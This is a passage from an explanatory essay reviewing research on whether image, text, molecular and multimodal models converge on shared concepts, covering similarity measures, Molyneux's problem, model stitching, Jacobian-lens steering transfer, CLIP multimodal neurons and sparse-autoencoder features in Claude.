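The within-category result fits less well with the conclusion. If the models represented categories similarly and differed mainly on the items within each one, RSA should be lowest within categories. Instead it is closer to the ceiling there than for all pairs. The figure for all pairs reflects very little of the order within categories, because in a sample with five photographs from each of 1,000 categories, fewer than one pair in a thousand joins two photographs from the same category. It depends almost entirely on comparisons such as whether a particular spaniel is further from a particular lorry than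 from a particular teapot. Image and text models differ considerably on such comparisons, and averaging the photographs in each category removes much of the difference.

"Fine structure" here covers at least two things. Agreement is moderate on the order of items within a category, and weaker on how each item's individual details affect its distance from everything else. Choosing the same nearest neighbour among millions is a separate, harder test.

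### Missing information or a different arrangement

Longer captions increase the agreement between image and text models but don't close the gap. The details that captions omit, as in the shelf example, therefore seem to explain only part of the disagreement. On the Wikipedia pictures, replacing the original captions with Gemini's descriptions and lengthening them raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, but the gains levelled off at about 250 words. On ImageNet, they levelled off between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two image models.

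Koepke and colleagues infer that the remaining gap reflects a difference in organisation. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each organism lives in a perceptual world determined by its senses. A tick's world consists largely of heat, and a bat's of echoes. On this view, the Umwelten of an image model and a text model overlap in their coarse structure, and a similarity score measures how well one can translate between them rather than how close they are to a common form.

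The levelling off is good evidence that short captions are not the whole problem, but the longer descriptions may still lack relevant information. Even 1,000 words leave out most of a photograph's visual detail, and extra sentences may describe things that barely affect the image model's vectors. The researchers also averaged each language model's vectors over the whole description, so one more detail among hundreds of words may hardly change the result.

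A different organisation, for its part, need not mean different concepts. Suppose that two models both represent a car's pose and its make, each as one number, and that the captions mention both. The image model multiplies pose by 3, and the text model multiplies make by 3. Take one car as the starting point, and compare it with two others:

| Car | Difference in pose | Difference in make | Distance in image model | Distance in text model |
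|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pose, other make | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Other pose, same make | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

This car has a different nearest neighbour in each model, so its neighbour score at $k = 1$ is 0. Yet both models have the same information and the same two concepts, and a linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's, as in the earlier example of dog, wolf and cat. This kind of stretching lowers neighbour scores, CKA and RSA, so a low score could mean either that the models lack each other's concepts or that they give the same concepts different weight.

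### Several captions for one picture

Most tests so far pair each image with one caption, even though many captions can fit the same image and vice versa. In the full Wikipedia collection, about a quarter of the images have more than one caption, and 7% of the captions belong to more than one image.

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect with a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and, separately, 11 generated captions for each real image. The neighbour score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. In an earlier version of the paper, they treated this kind of fall as further evidence against convergence, but in the current version they attribute it to the measure. Once a prompt has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of any one of them are mostly the other 11. The text model has only one copy of the prompt,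 so the prompt's neighbours have to be other prompts. RSA and CKA, calculated from the same vectors, barely changed.

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) also used several captions per picture but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's vectors from the other's, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on items they had not used for fitting. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same picture raised the correlation, up to about ten captions. Averaging the vectors of several generated images for the same caption also raised it, up to about seven images. When they shuffled the pairs, averaging had no benefit.

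Only five captions per picture came from people, and the rest were Gemini's paraphrases of those five. The paraphrases should add little new information about the picture, so the gains beyond five captions probably come from averaging out differences in wording. This suggests that some of the mismatch in tests with one caption comes from that caption's particular phrasing. It also means that averaging increases agreement partly by removing differences between individual captions, which a test of fine structure would need to preserve.

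He, Trott and Khosla's more direct evidence for fine agreement comes from human judgements of fit. They took 1,000 text prompts, each with two generated images, from which a person had chosen the better one. In all eight pairs of models, the preferred images had a closer linear relationship to the prompts than the rejected images. *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent* (2025), their shorter account of the work, concludes that agreement persists "at a finer grain".

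This is weaker evidence for a shared fine structure than it may seem. If a prompt asks for a horse on a beach and only one image has a recognisable horse, coarse agreement is enough to prefer that image. People may also prefer sharper or better-composed pictures. The test compares the average score of all the preferred images with that of all the rejected ones, so it doesn't show that the models would agree with people about any particular pair. He and colleagues also found that turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees didn't noticeably lower the scores, whereas removing the foreground objects or the background did. This suggests that the models mainly share information about objects and settings, which fits Koepke and colleagues' account.

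*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's similarity judgements also converge across images and text. In the study, 63 people judged the similarity of 100 photographed scenes and, separately, of 100 matching captions. Both sets of judgements predicted activity in a very similar network of brain areas while people viewed the scenes. But people can both see and read, and someone reading a caption can imagine the scene, so this agreement doesn't show that a learner given only images or only text would organize the scenes in the same way. In addition, 100 varied scenes are too few to test fine distinctions.

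Most of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from their methods. Koepke and colleagues compare unadjusted distances and, in their hardest test, require agreement among millions of alternatives, whereas He and colleagues use only about 1,000 items and allow a fitted map, which can undo stretching like that in the car example. They repeated their main tests with CKA, but that measure gives most weight to broad distinctions. Both studies could be right if the models share many concepts but weight them differently.

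### Video, sound, molecules and galaxies

The pattern for images also appears with video and sound. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model with a video model on 100,000 captioned videos and with an audio model on 100,000 captioned recordings. As each collection grew from 1,000 items to 100,000, agreement about the $k$ nearest neighbours fell for a small fixed $k$, but agreement about the nearest 1% stayed stable. Better language models were slightly more similar to the video model but no more similar to the audio model. The audio captions were short, which may have limited the scores.

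Scientific data allow a test on inputs less like everyday photographs and prose. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the representations of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, using a version of CKA restricted to close neighbours. Some of the models take molecules as strings of characters listing atoms and bonds, while others take the atoms' three-dimensional positions.

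String models and three-dimensional models showed clear agreement, though less than models of the same modality did. Ordinary language models also agreed strongly with the specialised string models when given the same strings. Protein models showed almost twice as much agreement between sequence and structure as the best small-molecule pairs showed between string and three-dimensional shape.

Redundant information explains much of this. A string describes how a molecule's atoms are bonded but doesn't state its shape. The small molecules in the test were near their most stable shapes, so the pattern of atoms and bonds contained most of the information that distinguished them. The string and the shape are therefore much closer to one-to-one observations than a photograph and its caption are.

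Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on structures like those in the training data, models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were also more similar to the best model. Strong models agreed, while weak ones differed from each other in many ways, and models with the same training data tended to group together. On larger molecules, far from what most of the models had seen, nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. On these molecules, the models grouped by architecture rather than by training data.

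Models can agree closely because they fail in the same way. If several models represented little more than the size of an unfamiliar molecule, they would agree closely but miss most of its chemistry. Agreement between models is convincing evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis only if their representations also support good predictions about the things they represent.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple linear readout could recover three properties of galaxies from each of eleven families of models. The properties were redshift (which indicates distance), mass in stars and the rate of star formation, all of which astronomers had already estimated independently. The researchers also tested whether the models with the best readouts were more similar to one another.

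One study compared images from different telescopes, and images with spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. For 18,600 galaxies with both an image and a spectrum, the better an image model captured the physics, the more its ten nearest neighbours for each galaxy overlapped with those of a spectrum model. This relationship remained after controlling for model family and size. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity between models' representations, showed no significant trend for the comparisons between telescopes and only a borderline one for the comparisons with spectra.

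Ten galaxies out of 18,600 are the nearest 0.05%, a neighborhood nearly twenty times narrower than the 1% used in the Wikipedia tests. This is some evidence that modalities can usefully agree on more than the coarsest distinctions, at least where both inputs depend on the same few physical properties. In the DINOv3 family, however, similarity rose with model size in only 9 of 27 comparisons, against 51 of 69 for the other families. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so the relationship they report may not hold for every way of training a model.

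### Whether other modalities converge toward language

If models of different modalities are becoming more alike, each may be moving toward the other, or only one may be moving. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) claims that representations of images and three-dimensional shapes converge toward the structure of language. The name refers to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language were the limits of his world.

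The usual similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can't detect a difference between directions. Zhang and colleagues used a round trip instead. They took an item, found its ten nearest neighbours in the text model, and then found the ten nearest neighbours of each of those in the image model. The trip succeeds if the original item is among this second set of neighbours. It can also start in the image model and return through the text model.

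Across 22 vision models and 29 language models, an average of 57.7% of trips succeeded when the text model came first and 56.6% when the image model came first. Success was higher with the text model first in 530 of the 638 pairs. For point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in three-dimensional space, the gap was 0.030 with a language model and 0.046 with an image model.

The asymmetry is consistent, but it doesn't show that anything is moving toward language. The experiments compared finished models rather than following them during training. If image models moved toward language as they improved, one might expect the gap to change with their size, but Zhang and colleagues report that it doesn't depend on scale. The largest gap also involves no language model.

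A difference in density could explain the asymmetry more simply. At the layers that match best, the language models' vectors lie closer together than those of most other models, and Zhang and colleagues' tests on artificial data show that such a difference is enough to produce it. The round-trip result may reflect that language models arrange items more compactly, which would not make them the point where all modalities converge.

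### What this means for coarse and fine concepts

There is good evidence that image models and text models share structure for broad kinds such as "car", "dog" and "building". The shared structure appears in neighbour scores, in how categories are arranged, and in the few largest directions of variation. This is also the least surprising result, given how much human choices shape both kinds of training data.

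Agreement on finer distinctions, such as makes of car or breeds of dog, seems to depend more on the captions. If the captions mention the distinction, the models can order items within a category in moderately similar ways. Agreement on pose, texture and exact arrangement seems less likely, even with long descriptions. The photographs an image model represents as most alike are a poor guide to which descriptions a text model represents as most alike.

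But the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts learners have, and a distance between two items combines all of a model's concepts into one number. To find out whether a text model has a concept of pose that matches an image model's, researchers have to look for that specific concept.

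## Carrying a concept from a text model into an image model

Looking for a text model's concept of a dog in a model trained only on photographs raises much the same question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688. Molyneux imagined a man, blind from birth, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch. He asked whether the man, if he suddenly gained his sight, could tell which was which just by looking. On the standard reading, which *Investigating what felt shapes look like* sets out, the question is whether vision and touch share a common spatial structure.

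### Having a concept and knowing its match

In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues published a test of five children and teenagers who had been blind from birth until surgery gave them sight. Within two days of the operation, they felt or looked at a simple shape and then picked it out from a pair. They scored 98% when they used touch both times and 92% when they used sight both times. When they felt the shape and then chose by sight, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three of them repeated this last test with new shapes, one after only five days, and were right about 80% of the time, according to Discover Magazine's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

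Schwenkler (2012) objected that the children may have failed because they could not yet see three-dimensional shape properly, in which case the result is weak evidence about the link between the senses. The children scored well on sight alone, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains that they could have done so by matching simple features such as the number of lines.

Later evidence is mixed. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) tested two boys born with cataracts in both eyes, and each matched touch to sight in 9 of 10 trials. But the boys had already been able to see for four or five days. A third boy, born with a cataract in only one eye, managed 6 of 10, which shows how noisy such small tests are. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks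 can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) avoided the delay by raising chicks in darkness with either smooth or bumpy objects. On first seeing light, the chicks that had touched smooth objects approached a smooth-looking one more than the other chicks did. This suggests that at least one species can link touch and sight for some textures before experiencing the two together.

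The children's results show that a child can reliably pick out a shape by touch and by sight without knowing that the shape they feel is the same as the one they see. Similarly, two models could have matching concepts of a dog without anyone knowing which direction in one model corresponds to which direction in the other.

Transfer between models therefore comes in three grades, depending on how much help it needs. In the most demanding, a direction found with text works on images without a map. Two separately trained models can't be expected to meet this standard, because training gives each its own arbitrary coordinates, so it is mainly useful inside a single model that takes both kinds of input. In the second, researchers work out a map from the two models' internal arrangements alone, without knowing which picture goes with which word. In the easiest, they fit the map to known pairs of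 pictures and words, or to pairs of matching names.

The children may have improved in the easiest way, by learning from paired examples, since anyone who watches their own hands pick up a cup sees and feels it at the same time. Held and colleagues left open whether separate experience of sight and touch would have been enough. With only a cube and a sphere, distances between objects could not have helped match the seen shapes to the felt ones, because the distance between the two is the same in both directions. Molyneux's man would have needed either more objects to compare or some structure within each shape, such as the cube's corners.

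### How much of the work a fitted map does

Model stitching uses a map fitted to pairs. He and colleagues describe an early example from 2022, in which Merullo and colleagues joined an image encoder to a language model. Both networks were frozen, meaning their weights stayed fixed. Training adjusted only a linear map from the encoder's output to vectors like those the language model uses for tokens. The combined model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. Koh and colleagues did something similar in the other direction in 2023.

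A linear map can combine, stretch and discard directions, but it can't untangle a tangled representation. If the stitched model can tell dogs from cats, the image encoder must already have separated them in a fairly simple way. The two models may still arrange their concepts differently, because, as noted earlier, a linear map can often be fitted even between models that have nothing in common.

Suppose an image model gives each of 500 kinds of object its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A linear map fitted to 500 pairs of directions and word vectors can send every direction to the vector for the right word. A linear map could match the directions to the wrong words equally well, because perpendicular directions can be mapped to any set of vectors. Perfect performance on those 500 kinds would therefore not be evidence of shared structure.

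Testing the map on a kind of object left out of the fitting distinguishes the two cases. If "elephant" has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the pairs used for fitting give no information about where to send it. If the model instead represents an elephant as a combination of "animal", "grey" and "large", a map fitted to mice, lorries and battleships may carry it to roughly the right place, but only if both models build the concept from corresponding parts.

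Other controls help show why a transfer succeeded. Refitting the map to shuffled pairs provides a baseline. Replacing the trained encoder with an untrained one shows how much the network's design and the raw input contribute. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents it from stretching one model's arrangement to fit the other's.

He and colleagues tested their linear maps on items left out of the fitting, but these were everyday scenes similar to those used in the fitting, so the test was easier than one on new concepts. The results also depended on which layers the maps connected. Early layers of the image models predicted the text models' vectors poorly, while even early layers of the text models could predict late layers of the image models. This suggests that an image model needs more processing before a linear map can use its concepts.

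### Matching without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match categories of photographs to their names using only distances. They averaged an image model's vectors over the photographs in each category, and a text model's vectors over several phrases containing each name. Write $D^{I}_{ij}$ for the distance between categories $i$ and $j$ in the image model, and $D^{T}_{kl}$ for the distance between names $k$ and $l$ in the text model. They then looked for the matching $\pi$ that minimises

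$$\sum_{i,j}\left(D^{I}_{ij} - D^{T}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2.$$

If two groups of photographs are close together, their names should be close together too. Ten groups can be matched to ten names in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all.

This method easily confuses close neighbours. Suppose the image model puts dogs at distance 1 from cats and 5 from lorries, and cats at distance 6 from lorries. The text model also puts "dog" at distance 1 from "cat", but puts "dog" at 6 from "lorry" and "cat" at 5. The best matching then labels the dogs as cats and the cats as dogs, with zero error.

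Schnaus and colleagues tried many combinations of models on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two image collections with the same ten categories. Most combinations beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The best results came from DINOv2 models and reached 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10. They could be unstable, though. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 69.5% over random selections of photographs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

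These tests used no pairs of pictures and words, but people had already sorted the photographs into the right ten groups. In a harder version, software grouped the photographs by the similarity of their vectors, and the method then matched the groups to the ten names. The best combination labelled 51% of the photographs correctly, which is well above chance but far below the accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

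The evidence is weaker for larger sets of categories. Schnaus and colleagues took two collections of 100 categories each and looked for subsets that an image model and a text model arranged alike. Many subsets of fewer than 40 categories could be matched accurately, and accuracy fell as the subsets grew. This shows that image and text models arrange some sizeable groups of concepts alike. But the researchers used the correct pairing to choose the subsets, and someone without any pairs would not know which ones to try.

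The difficulty is partly computational, because the number of possible matchings grows enormously with the number of categories. It also comes from the limited agreement on fine structure described earlier. Small differences between models don't matter when there are only a few broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, because these are far apart, but a hundred categories include many that are easy to swap.

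Some of the agreement may not need a trained image model. Schnaus and colleagues found that the correct pairing of pictures and captions scored higher than shuffled pairings even when they used an untrained network or raw pixels, though the scores were lower than for trained models. They suggest this is because photographs of related things often have similar colours, such as the green of the landscape behind many animals.

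### The Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used pairs of matching names to fit their maps, but restricted the maps to rotations and tested them on names left out of the fitting. They compared directions by what those directions make a model do, whereas most earlier studies compared the vectors that models produce for an input. To do this, they used the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 to study Claude, Anthropic's language model.

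In a language model, the lens works as follows:

1. Take the vector $h$ at some inner layer and the vector $h_L$ at the end of the network. Apart from a final rescaling, each possible next word $t$ has the score $u_t^{\top}h_L$, where $u_t$ is that word's output vector.
2. Change $h$ by a small amount $\delta$. The final vector changes by approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each number in $h$ affects each number in $h_L$.
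3. The Jacobian depends on the text the model is reading, so average it over many passages. Include the effects on later positions in the text as well as the current one. Call the result $\bar{J}$.
4. On average, word $t$'s score then changes by $u_t^{\top}\bar{J}\delta$. This equals $v_t^{\top}\delta$ if we define $v_t = \bar{J}^{\top}u_t$.

The vector $v_t$ is the word's lens vector. Among all small changes of a given size, a change in this direction raises the word's score the most. For a toy model with two numbers at each layer, let

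$$\bar{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_{\text{dog}} = \bar{J}^{\top}u_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first inner number by 0.1 raises the score of "dog" by 0.1, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.25.

The approximation holds for small changes, but steering a model requires large ones, so Murphy and Brostow checked whether lens vectors steer the models they come from. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's lens vector at a middle layer made that word the top prediction for at least 92% of the words they tried.

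They compared lens vectors across 45 models, including 23 language models from five families and 19 image classifiers. Between language models from different families, debiased CKA over 1,456 words reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The output vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64, and replacing the layers in between with random ones while keeping the trained output vectors gave 0.57. The trained layers therefore add to the agreement, but much of it comes from how models arrange words at the output.

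### Rotating a direction into another language model

To carry a direction from one model to another, Murphy and Brostow centred both sets of lens vectors and found the rotation, with reflections allowed, that best aligned the vectors for the words used for fitting. This map never stretches the vectors, but when the models have different widths, it drops the directions that have no counterpart before rotating the rest. For comparison, they also fitted an unrestricted linear map to the same words using ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

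Between language models, they fitted each map to 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. The test covered 56 directed pairs of models from different families. For each test word, they added the carried vector to the receiving model and recorded how the scores of about 2,500 other words changed. A good "dog" vector should raise "kennel" more than "invoice", in the same proportions as the receiving model's own "dog" vector does. They measured this with a rank correlation:

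| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted to shuffled words | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

The paper's headline figure of 92% is the ratio of the rotation's correlation to the linear map's, which is about the same at both depths. It doesn't mean that the rotated vector has 92% of the effect. On the target word, the rotation did at least as well as the linear map. In middle layers, it made the target the top prediction in 95.5% of tests, compared with 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector.

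Murphy and Brostow closed most of the remaining gap by rescaling each model's directions according to how much they vary in that model, then rotating. This raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77. Language models from different families therefore seem to share many directions but weight them differently, as in the earlier example of two models that both represent a car's pose and make.

A rotation is meaningful to test inside these networks because the angles between lens vectors are real properties of a model. As explained earlier, one can apply any invertible linear map to a language model's final vectors and compensate for it in the output vectors. Inner layers allow less freedom, because the next layer usually begins by dividing each vector by its length. After stretching the vectors along one axis, this step would rescale each of them by a different factor, and no fixed linear adjustment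 could undo that. Rotations and uniform scaling don't cause this problem, and both preserve angles.

This still doesn't explain why two models would have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow also trained small image classifiers with this length-dividing step replaced by another operation, and the rotation did no worse relative to the linear map. They conjecture that the angles are similar because the models learn the same relations among concepts, but they have not tested this.

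### From words to pictures

The experiments across modalities use three kinds of receiving model: Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images; SDXL, which draws a picture from a written prompt; and 19 image classifiers, which sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories and have never been given any text. The table shows how well a rotation worked on words and categories that were not used to fit it.

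| Direction carried | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiving model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters) | names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | rise in the target's score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | rise in the target's score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

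(The last two rows give the rise relative to the other categories, in natural-log units. Each map in the Qwen3-VL row uses the strength that worked best in separate trials.)

Murphy and Brostow traced each word's effect in Qwen3-VL back through the language part of the model to the patches, the small squares into which the model divides an image. They took the difference between the lens vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama, a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to the patches of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified an elephant in the photograph.

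The effect was also limited to the part of the image that was steered. When they placed two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and added the vector to only one half, the model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. This never happened with a rotation fitted to shuffled words. Steering also changed the model's answers to questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had legs or wheels. When the correct answers for the old and new objects differed, the model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering.

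Some of the effect does not depend on what is in the picture. The same kind of vector still made Qwen3-VL name the new object 26% of the time when added to a plain grey image, and 38% of the time when added to photographs of unrelated objects.

The Qwen3-VL and SDXL results are poor evidence that separately trained models converge, because both models were trained on images paired with text, which had already connected images with words. In SDXL, the vector entered the part of the model that represents the written prompt, not the part that draws. Even in Qwen3-VL, the lens defines a direction among image patches by its effect on the words the model produces. Both results still show that a direction from a text-only model can be useful in a system that handles images.

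The image classifiers give a cleaner test. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 582 to 588 category names and tested it on 120 other categories, after removing their close relatives from the fitting set. They used the names only to match the classifier's categories to words in the language model. All 437 pairs of classifier and language model showed positive transfer in both directions, while rotations fitted to shuffled names had almost no effect.

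But the transfer was partial. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the target category by about 22, whereas the classifier's own vector, with a rise of 13.5, multiplies them by about 730,000. The rotation also often carried something like "a dog of some kind" instead of a particular breed. About two-thirds of the rise was shared with the target's closest relatives in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and the target rose more than all of these relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

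The result also doesn't seem to depend on all the models having the same architecture. In a supplement, Murphy and Brostow carried directions between video classifiers that recognise actions, including a convolutional network, which works differently from a transformer. A rotation fitted to 318 actions had 98% of the effect of the best linear map when tested on 80 other actions. The video classifiers, which were trained without any text, also arranged 40 actions in a similar way to text-only language models.

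### What people contributed to the match

People chose and named the classifiers' categories, and ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, so it is unsurprising that a classifier has something corresponding to "spaniel". To support the convergence claim, a learner would have to find that category without being told about it.

The labels don't explain the whole result, though. During training, each category was just an arbitrary number, which didn't indicate that a spaniel is more like a terrier than like a lorry. The classifier must have learned that relation mostly from the photographs, and the language model from text. A rotation could not carry new categories across unless the two models arranged categories in somewhat similar ways. So the experiment is evidence that the models share relations between categories, but much weaker evidence about whether learners would choose the same categories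 in the first place.

Image models trained without labels would be a better test of that, but the lens gave a negative result on them. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and compared their lens vectors with those of language models. On a nearest-neighbour score adjusted for chance, agreement was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for networks with random inner layers. Yet the ordinary activations of the same models scored 0.215 against the language models. The label-free models may well have the relevant concepts, but the added classifier may not let the lens detect them well. A video encoder trained without labels did agree with other video models when read through a larger classifier, but that classifier had been trained on labelled actions.

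GloVe vectors are a much simpler source than a language model, since they are computed only from how often words occur near one another. A rotation fitted to GloVe vectors made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51% of tests, compared with 87% for lens vectors from language models. Much of what transfers may therefore be a broad arrangement of words that can already be found in these counts.

All these results come from one team's preprint, and they concern steering. A direction that makes a model say "elephant" may not reliably detect elephants, so a monitor that uses a direction carried over from a text model would still need testing on images.

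### What text teaches about how things look

A concept can transfer from text to images only if the model has learned something from text that corresponds to what images show. The agreement between language models and the text-free classifiers suggests that language models do learn this. Over 161 category names, the lens vectors of the two kinds of model had a nearest-neighbour score of 0.245, where 0 is chance. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled the names only within broad categories, the score stayed below about 0.07, so the agreement is not just a matter of grouping animals with animals.

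He and colleagues cite related findings. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recover some of the structure of human perception, including the spiral arrangement of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart seem alike. They also reported that GPT-4 relied mainly on associations from text when predicting people's perceptual judgements, even though it could accept images. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) found that models trained only on text can encode much of the experience-related meaning of words.

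A model can learn such things without anything like seeing, just as it can learn about red from sentences about tomatoes and fire engines. Asking a language model to think visually doesn't appear to add much. When Murphy and Brostow had four models write about each object, asking them to imagine seeing it rather than simply describe it made no clear difference to how closely the models' activations agreed with those of the image classifiers.

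## Whether a model that takes both images and text uses one concept or two

If one model takes both images and text, a dog detector built from sentences might also work on images without any map between the two. The model could have one "dog" concept that both a photograph and a word activate, or two concepts that training has connected. It could name dogs correctly in either case, so correct answers don't show which it has.

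*Understanding the modality gap in vision language models* explains that vision-language models mostly follow one of two designs. A contrastive model such as CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, which produce vectors in a shared space. An adapter-based model uses a form of the stitching described earlier, in which a trained adapter converts an image encoder's vectors into ones that a language model can use. The language model then processes image patches and words in the same layers.

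### One feature or two linked features

A shared feature, in the sense introduced earlier, responds to the concept in both modalities, and changing it has the same effect on the output in both. A direction can meet the first condition without being a shared feature. Suppose pictures of dogs activate the direction (1, 0) and the word "dog" activates (0, 1), so the two features are separate. The direction halfway between them responds to both with a strength of 0.71. But removing it from the picture's vector leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the picture feature keeps half its strength. Removing a shared feature would leave nothing of the concept.

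Changing a model's behaviour on both images and text doesn't by itself show that the model uses one concept. Near the end of a network, a direction that makes the model write "dog" will affect its answers about both photographs and sentences, even if earlier layers detect dogs separately in each. Whether the model uses one concept or two can therefore differ from layer to layer.

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between translating one set of representations into another and matching their concepts one to one. Suppose a model represents pictures with the features "dog" and "cat", and sentences with "pet" and "barking animal". "Dog" translates to "pet" plus "barking animal", and "cat" to "pet" alone, so translation is easy even though no feature has a one-to-one counterpart. In their experiments,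 training for either good translation or matching concepts did not reliably produce the other. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts something closer to matching for separate concepts such as speed and temperature.

### A unit for Spider-Man

The best-known candidate for a shared feature comes from CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a unit near the end of CLIP's image encoder that responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings, and to the word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares it to a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, older image classifiers had face units that barely responded to drawings of faces.

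The word reaches this unit as a picture of writing, because CLIP's image encoder never receives tokens and a separate network processes typed text. The unit therefore shows that one network can bring together photographs, drawings and lettering, but not pixels and tokens. Goh and colleagues confirmed that adding written words to a picture could make CLIP misclassify it, although they tested the whole model and not this unit.

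The CLIP unit that responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider" is weak evidence for natural abstractions, because OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions. A photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume and a picture of the word are both likely to have captions containing "spider", so the training objective rewards the encoder for representing them similarly. The unit also seems more to group things by name than to summarize a physical system. A spider and a man in a red suit share a word and a logo, but knowing about one is little help in predicting what the other will do.

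### Sparse autoencoders

Many individual units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely moved from units to directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activation vectors. In a common version, it turns each vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero, and rebuilds the vector from what is left:

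$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, and the corresponding entry of $z$ is how strongly that feature is active. A photograph of a dog on a lawn might be represented as 3 times a "dog" direction plus 2 times a "grass" direction. Training does not guarantee that people can interpret a feature, so researchers inspect the inputs that activate it most.

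In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using activations from text only. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. This was early evidence that, in a large model, a direction found using text can also respond to the same subject in images. But the best-known intervention on the feature, which made Claude describe itself as the bridge, was done in written conversation, so it didn't test whether the feature has the same effect when the model processes images. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no rigorous way to check whether its features capture what the model computes.

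In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) ran both kinds of test on newer Claude models, although all their inputs were text. They used faces and animals drawn in ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and in SVG, a code that specifies shapes by position, size and colour. They removed every comment that could identify the drawing. One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

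The feature depended on the surrounding drawing. An "@" alone did not activate it, but an "@" below a few characters that suggested a forehead did. The order of the code also mattered in a dog that a person had drawn in SVG, where no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the line for the nose after the lines for the eyes. That change probably barely altered the picture, so these features depend on the order in which the model reads the code as well as on what the code depicts.

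Tarng and colleagues found features that responded to plain sentences about smiles or cats, then changed the strength of those features while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew a face. Turning down a "say smile" feature produced a frown in both SVG and ASCII art. In SVG, turning it down about half as far produced a straight mouth. Turning up "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

These features pass both tests across prose, code and character drawings. The result doesn't extend to photographs, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary, giving examples but not a count of how many features behave this way. Tarng and colleagues also found that steering the model works better with features that lead it to produce a smile than with features that recognise one, so even within text the model can have more than one feature for "smile".

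### Why images and text occupy separate regions

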